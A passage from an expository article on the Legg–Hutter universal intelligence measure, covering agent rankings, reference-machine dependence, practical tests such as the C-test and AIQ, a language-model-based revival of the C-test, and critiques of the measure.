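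Thompson sampling does badly on a family of bandits in which the first lever gives a reward of 1 − ε, one other lever gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bandits, one for each possible position of the best lever, with ε = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever and has a value of 0.95. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because the first lever isn't the best one in any bandit it could draw. Instead it tries the other levers, and needs about 500 attempts on average to find the best one.

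Even if the agent tests each lever only once, its value is about 0.01. Over 1,000 steps it loses about 500 reward, while the Bayes-optimal agent loses 50. For n bandits over n steps, Leike and colleagues give these losses as n/2 and εn.

But Thompson sampling eventually finds the lever that gives a reward of 1 and keeps pulling it, while the Bayes-optimal agent stays at 0.95 forever. The Bayes-optimal agent gets a far higher score on this family but does worse than Thompson sampling by the standard of asymptotic optimality.

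### How much does the reference machine matter?

The weights depend on a universal Turing machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If a 10-bit compiler translates between two such machines, an environment's weight can differ between them by a factor of up to 1,024, which can reverse a ranking of agents.

In the example with three environments, suppose another machine needs 3 bits for A and 1 bit for C. The fixed agent's score falls to 0.375, while the learner's is 0.63, so changing the lengths of two programs by two bits each reverses the agents' ranking.

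*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows how strongly an agent's score can depend on the choice of prior. A universal prior can give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the reward is 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI, still planning with its old prior, then scores at most 0.001, while every agent with a different first action scores above 0.999. A dogmatic prior can also give a policy of doing nothing almost the highest possible score.

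More generally, Leike and Hutter's buddy environments imply that if two deterministic policies act differently after some history both can produce, no ranking of the two holds for every universal prior. One such environment favours the first policy and another favours the second. Under a universal prior that puts nearly all its weight on one of these environments, the favoured policy ranks higher.

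Rankings can still be useful if researchers choose the machine in advance and state it with the result. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the order of agents can change, but Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly capable agents. Contrived machines don't refute that expectation, but the two-bit reversal suggests that a small difference between agents with different strengths means little until it appears on several plausible machines.

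### Why finite results can't settle a claim about the limit

Suppose a tester has run an agent in any finite number of environments, any finite number of times.

1. One of the runs was the longest. If it lasted m steps, the results depend only on how the agent chooses its first m actions.
2. Change the agent so that it repeats a single action forever after step m. It gives the same results with the same probabilities. But some computable environment gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for another after step m, so the changed agent is not asymptotically optimal. Good results therefore can't establish asymptotic optimality.
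3. Change the original agent so that it behaves like Inq after step m instead. The test results again stay the same. A finite history leaves the true environment with positive weight, so under geometric discounting Inq's theorem applies from that point, and the changed agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. Bad results therefore can't refute asymptotic optimality.
4. Further tests can only increase m, and the same two changes are then possible at a later step.

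Only knowledge of how an agent works can settle whether it is asymptotically optimal across an infinite class of environments. Inq's guarantee comes from a proof about its rule for choosing actions. An ordinary program, with or without random bits, is certain to fail in some computable environment, so no test is needed.

The score is easier to estimate from finite data. With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping each run after 66 steps changes the estimate by less than 0.001. If the tester draws 10,000 environments at random according to their weights, the standard error of the average is at most 0.005. Drawing the environments is the hard part, because no program can calculate K, and a randomly chosen program may run forever without producing a reward.

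Legg and Hutter compare measuring how good an agent is with testing whether a sequence is random. No set of statistical tests can prove that a sequence has no pattern, but people use such tests anyway. They think researchers should keep the ideal definition and improve the tests, since a definition based on particular tests would encourage people to design sequences that pass them.

### Tests that people have run

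The earliest usable test of this kind, the C-test of 1998, contains letter series like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The test measures complexity with Levin's Kt, which a computer can calculate. Kt is the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. *Universal Intelligence* criticises the C-test for being passive. The person or program taking the test only predicts, so the test can't measure exploration.

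*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes the interactive anytime test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe introduced in 2010. The test starts with very simple environments, then adjusts their complexity and the speed of interaction to the subject's performance. The tester can stop at any moment, but more time gives a more accurate result. The designers chose a class of environments that would separate good subjects from poor ones. The result reflects the complexity and speed the subject can handle, rather than an average over all environments.

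A prototype test gave the same exercises, through different interfaces, to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that the test's environments had 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them. Rewards and punishments moved through the states along a fixed random path. The test estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common compression program.

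People did no better than Q-learning on the prototype test. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, had set out to check whether the measured difference between people and the algorithm would match the real difference one would expect. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly, noting that it didn't adapt to the subject and that its patterns were simple and had no noise or social behaviour. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the result. Judging a test by whether people win also makes it depend more on human expectations than its designers intended.

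Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original score. They used random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as environments. Random generation produces short programs more often, so a plain average of the agent's rewards gives more weight to simple environments. They called this average the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

They made several changes so that the test could run:

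- They added an instruction that produces random symbols, so that some environments are stochastic.
- They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit.
- Rewards ran from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determined whether to reverse their sign. An agent that acts at random therefore has an expected score of zero.
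- They used runs of fixed length without discounting, because discounting would give the least weight to the later steps, where the agent has learned the most.

The main experiments used 10,000 sampled programs per test, with fewer for MC-AIXI, a slow approximation of AIXI. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest score to highest, they were an agent that acted at random, one that tracked only the average reward of each action, three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI. In shorter runs, all the scores fell and MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents because its more complex model takes longer to learn, so the ranking can depend on the length of the run.

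The agents' ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20. They call their results a single data point on the reference-machine problem, since all these variants are forms of BF. Nearly 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer. Programs shorter than five symbols gave uninteresting environments, and Legg and Veness found many with about 30 symbols incomprehensible.

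### Language models as reference machines

Recent work more often uses the Legg–Hutter score as a concept than as a test. Genewein and colleagues base their continuum of machine intelligence on it so that they don't have to define exact thresholds. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much energy intelligence requires, calls the score practically uncomputable and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite set of tasks.

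*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revives the C-test, using a language model as the reference machine and hints in ordinary English as the programs. For the series "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", a suitable hint is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A question's difficulty, in bits, is the lowest total of two terms among the hints that work. The first term is how improbable the hint is under the model, given the visible part of the series. The second is the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model needs to produce the continuation.

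Each question must also have a clear answer, so no other rule of similar complexity may fit the series but continue it differently. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement. The next letter is c if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

The system generated 151 series, of which 107 gave consistent results. Of those, 71 had a clear answer when the model Qwen3-14B was the reference machine, and the model could solve 51 with a hint. Hernández-Orallo gave the 51 questions to twelve language models. The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79. Ten of the models also appear in an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and the rank correlation between the two measures of their ability was 0.76.

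The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the twelve models, fell below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest question measured 380 bits. A small model could therefore certify questions that much stronger models usually fail, although it produced few of them.

The reference machine still affects the results. With Phi-4 in place of Qwen3-14B, only 38 questions passed every check. In a ranking by the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls to one third, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 stay first and second, but Claude Fable 5.1 moves from fifth to third.

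Like the original C-test, the new test involves only prediction, so it can't show whether an agent explores enough. Hernández-Orallo suggests using small games next and basing difficulty on the complexity of a game's solution instead of the game itself. A complex game with a simple solution would then be rated as easy.

### Objections to the score

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Legg and Hutter defend the appeal by arguing that infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight and that ordinary IQ tests already reward a preference for simplicity. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial gives the same four numbers and then 58. These arguments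 give a reason to favour simple environments, but they don't show that the weight should halve with every extra bit.

Some critics cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no general method beats any other when all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are unequal. They are correct, but this makes the choice of weights even more important.

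*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) questions whether a single measure can combine all environments, because the weights assume that success in one is comparable with success in another. Legg and Hutter accept this comparison to get a common scale. Asymptotic optimality avoids it, since no amount of success in one environment makes up for failure in another, but it doesn't determine which of two failing agents is better.

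Another objection is that reward measures only outward behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block, for example, described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. *Universal Intelligence* answers that an agent with a very high score can do a huge range of things, and that the definition doesn't depend on how it does them. Understanding and consciousness, on this view, count only if they affect performance. But with a short horizon, a high score guarantees much less than this answer suggests, because a table of AIXI's first 66 actions scores almost as high as AIXI and is useless afterwards.

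Legg and Hutter also admit that reward measures two abilities together, finding out what the task is and carrying it out. A low score may mean only that the agent never discovered what earns reward.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo question how well one test can serve every possible subject. Even if the task is the same for everyone, the tester has to find an interface, a speed and a kind of reward that suit each subject. Ten options for each make 1,000 combinations, and a poor result under one of them may not reflect the subject's ability. They give the example of people with locked-in syndrome, whom doctors have mistaken for being in a vegetative state because nobody had found a way for them to answer. Making first contact with such patients can take months or years.

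A fully universal test would therefore have to search all these combinations for the subject's best result. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that such a test must adapt to the subject as it runs, and they expect narrower tests for a known range of subjects to be more common in the near future.
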